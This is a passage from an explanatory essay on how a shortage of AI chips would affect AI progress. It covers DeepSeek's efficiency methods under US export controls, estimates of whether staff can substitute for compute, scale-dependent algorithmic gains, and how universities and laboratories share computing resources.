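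Nordhaus also estimates separate rates for each decade, which were even faster around 1990 and would give an improvement of about 4,300 times over the period. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates an improvement of roughly ten times every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or 1,000 times over the period, though it relies partly on earlier work by Nordhaus.

The indexes differ mainly because the government prices whole machines, including disk drives and other parts that got cheaper more slowly, while Nordhaus prices calculation alone. His measure is closer to what someone training a statistical model needs, so 64 is probably too low. But even by the government index that fell most slowly, a laboratory with a quarter of its old budget could have bought twice as much computing.

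Statistical methods such as IBM's speech recognition needed cheaper computing before they could run on home computers. Neural networks also benefited from cheaper computing. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Bell Labs began training networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, and worked on special chips for them. The Bell Labs system went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. If computing prices had stayed at their 1987 level, a training run that took one day in 1999 would have taken 64 days for the same money, or nearly three years by Nordhaus's measure.

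Computing prices later fell more slowly. AI Impacts found that computing per dollar grew 15 to 26% a year from about 2011 to 2017, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes 10 to 16 years. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models has grown four- or fivefold every year since 2010. Most of that growth must have come from bigger budgets and from chips designed for neural networks.

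Developers therefore now depend on getting more chips as well as cheaper ones. The total supply has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the supply stopped growing for two years, developers would have less than a tenth of the compute they would have had on the old trend.

### DeepSeek under export controls

Frey expects developers who are short of chips to find ways to need fewer. In DT Next, he recalls how American businesses responded to the petrol queues of the 1970s with more efficient engines and better-insulated homes. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example from AI.

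The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek the following year, so it has always worked under the controls. (Frey writes that it has done so since 2018, which must be a mistake.) Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This makes DeepSeek a closer precedent for a supply-driven pause than any laboratory of the 1990s.

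One of the two main ways DeepSeek saves compute is its mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary neural network uses all its parameters (adjustable numbers) to process every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts network contains many alternative groups of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process it. If a layer has eight equal experts and the router picks two, the layer does about a quarter of the calculation it would do using all eight. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so nobody has to decide what each expert is for.

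This design reduces calculation but not storage, because the chips still have to hold all eight experts. That is a drawback when memory is scarce.

The other method, low-precision training, helps with both. Developers normally train with 16 bits for each number. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and chips can process them faster, but eight bits can represent only 256 different values, and four bits only 16. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) reports that the top speed of one large Nvidia system doubles when it goes from 16 bits to 8 and doubles again at 4.

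Rounding errors can build up until the network stops learning properly. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) warns that developers have to find out where precision matters. For its V3 model, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scale. If every number in a block lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the program can use all 256 values for that narrow range. Eight-bit training saved V3 about 16 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on each chip.

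DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that training it took 2.788 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, and V3 did better than that model on most of the tests DeepSeek ran.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two successors. The last column of the table is a rough estimate based on a standard rule of six calculations per active parameter per token of training text.

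| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Training text | Training calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

By this estimate, V4-Flash took about a quarter less calculation than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, its basic version beat that of V3.2, an improved V3, on most benchmarks. When working with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's calculation for each new token and 10% of its memory for keeping track of the earlier text. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro's reasoning to be about three to six months behind the best models of the time.

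These savings are large, but it is hard to show that scarcity caused them. Companies with plenty of chips also want to save money, which is why Google researchers were already building large mixture-of-experts networks in 2017 and Nvidia's own training software supports both methods.

The best evidence for Frey is that DeepSeek's engineers tried hardest to save time moving data between chips. They trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rules. It did most AI calculations as fast as the unrestricted version but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. This is a serious handicap for a mixture-of-experts network, whose experts sit on different chips. The engineers arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was travelling between them, which a company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do. They did the same for V4.

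### When everybody is short

The export controls slowed the growth of DeepSeek's compute but didn't stop it, since V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3. DeepSeek could also learn from competitors abroad that had far more chips. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own, R1, four months later. OpenAI had kept most of its training method secret, but DeepSeek at least knew that such a model was possible. V4's training also uses Muon, a procedure for adjusting weights that other researchers had published and tested.

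If every developer ran short of chips at once, nobody would have spare ones to be the first to try ideas that need a lot of computing power. A company six months behind the leaders could catch up, but it would then have no one to follow.

A general shortage would help efficiency research by drawing many more people into it. The leading laboratories have the most chips and some of the most skilled engineers, and at the moment they can often solve a problem by ordering more hardware. Without that option, their best engineers might find ways to save compute that DeepSeek has missed.

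### Research also needs compute

Finding a better method usually means training networks to test it, and most of those networks never become products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. They cite similar estimates for Chinese companies. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered only V3's final training, so if that was also about 10% of the project's compute, computing for the whole project would have cost about $56 million.

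*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies whether a laboratory could make up for missing experiments by hiring more or cleverer people. More careful researchers might run fewer experiments and choose them better, but a good idea may be worth little until somebody tests it on a large network.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, compute and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in total. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If it rose a lot, people and compute are probably good substitutes. If it hardly rose, the two probably have to be used together, like drivers and buses.

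Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses 1% more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated it in two ways:

- Treating all research compute alike, they got 2.58. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee.
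- Counting instead how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people can't replace experiments at all.

The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell, so an experiment at their scale cost more each year.

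The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that compute is fixed and that people and compute start out equally important.

| Number of researchers | Research effort if the elasticity is 2.58 | Research effort if the elasticity is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 4.6 | 1 |
| 100 times as many | 35 | 1 |

A rich company could make up for much of a hardware shortage by hiring more staff if the higher elasticity is correct, but the new staff would contribute nothing if the lower one is.

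The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always spent one-third as much on it as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI that year implies it spent nine times as much on research compute as on training, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of research. Assuming a fixed ratio is especially problematic for the second method, because it means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes.

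Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the compute or both.

AI systems can do some of the research, but they need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a shortage, chips used to run AI programmers would be unavailable for experiments.

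Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether AI's contribution could keep progress accelerating without growth in compute or human staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their estimate, making training 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by 6.5 points, but the next improvement of that size takes 2.7 times as much research effort to find. To keep progress from slowing, those 6.5 points must therefore make research 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. They put the actual gain since the launch of AI coding agents at around 9% per point. Progress would therefore slow if hardware stopped growing, if these estimates are right, but both percentages are very uncertain and the gain per point has been rising.

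### Savings that appear only at large scale

An earlier study had estimated that better methods made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small modern network, replaced its improvements one at a time with older methods, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so together they made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying them.

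Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. Most language models have used the Transformer design since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one word at a time. The Transformers' advantage grew with scale. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

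Extending this trend to the largest training runs of 2023, they could account for an efficiency gain of 3,360 times:

| Source of the gain | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else | 2.6 times |

The first two depend on scale and, measured logarithmically, make up 88% of the total. At very small scales, all the progress of those years might amount to only a 20-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. Over five years, that compounds to about 8 times and 98 times.

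If this is right, a limit on compute would also limit how much developers gain from better methods, because the largest gains have come from using those methods on ever larger networks. Gundlach and colleagues add that the limit would make better methods harder to find, since an idea that shows little benefit in a small test may work very well in a large one.

In 2020, for example, OpenAI researchers published a formula for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text (second row of the table). In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 networks and found that developers should have been using much more text. Researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size of the networks in the 2020 study.

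The Transformer is a counterexample. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced it, reports that the largest version trained in three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best existing translation systems. That was enough to show that the design was promising, and researchers needed much larger computers only to find out how promising.

The figures for 2023 are also a long extrapolation. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, making it thousands of times smaller than the leading models of that year, and better settings for the old LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also left out newer methods such as reasoning models. DeepSeek's record suggests that developers can still find useful savings. But a mixture-of-experts design saves only about a factor of two, by the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, and developers can't keep halving numerical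 precision once they reach four bits. A freeze would probably bring a few years of quick savings and then slower progress.

### Who gets the machines

After the expert-systems boom, jobs and grants were scarce, though machines were available. In a hardware shortage, a laboratory could keep all its staff on full pay while many of them waited to use a machine.

University researchers already work in roughly these conditions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips most AI runs on) at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more online. V3's final training run would take nearly 80 years on four chips.

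Universities share their machines in different ways. In Australia, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users, or about one between three. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic computing clusters there. Ten serve only particular research groups, and twelve require outsiders to submit a proposal for other scientists to review. At nine, a simple request is enough. (These clusters do all kinds of scientific computing, not just AI.)

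All of these sharing rules tend to favour people who are already well placed. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing facilities and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*.

Researchers with few chips can still do influential work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025. A small minority of the papers reported most of the computing power, but citations and awards were spread much more evenly, and computing power explained little about which papers other researchers cited. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which covers large general-purpose models, found a clearer link between computing power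 and the number of papers, especially in companies. Both studies count only published work, so they miss ideas that researchers dropped because they didn't have enough chips.

Companies would face a harder version of the same choice. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for research and 200 researchers. It can give each researcher 50 chips, but then nobody can test an idea at large scale. Or it can give five teams 2,000 chips each, and everyone else has to work out ideas on paper or join one of those teams. The second plan is better for finding the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe, but a few managers would choose which ideas to pursue, much as a few ARPA officials did in the 1960s.

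Researchers who get less compute may leave even though their salaries are safe. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the following May and wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. AI specialists have far more places to go now than those who lost jobs in 1990, so a compute shortage is more likely to move them between laboratories than to drive them out of the field.
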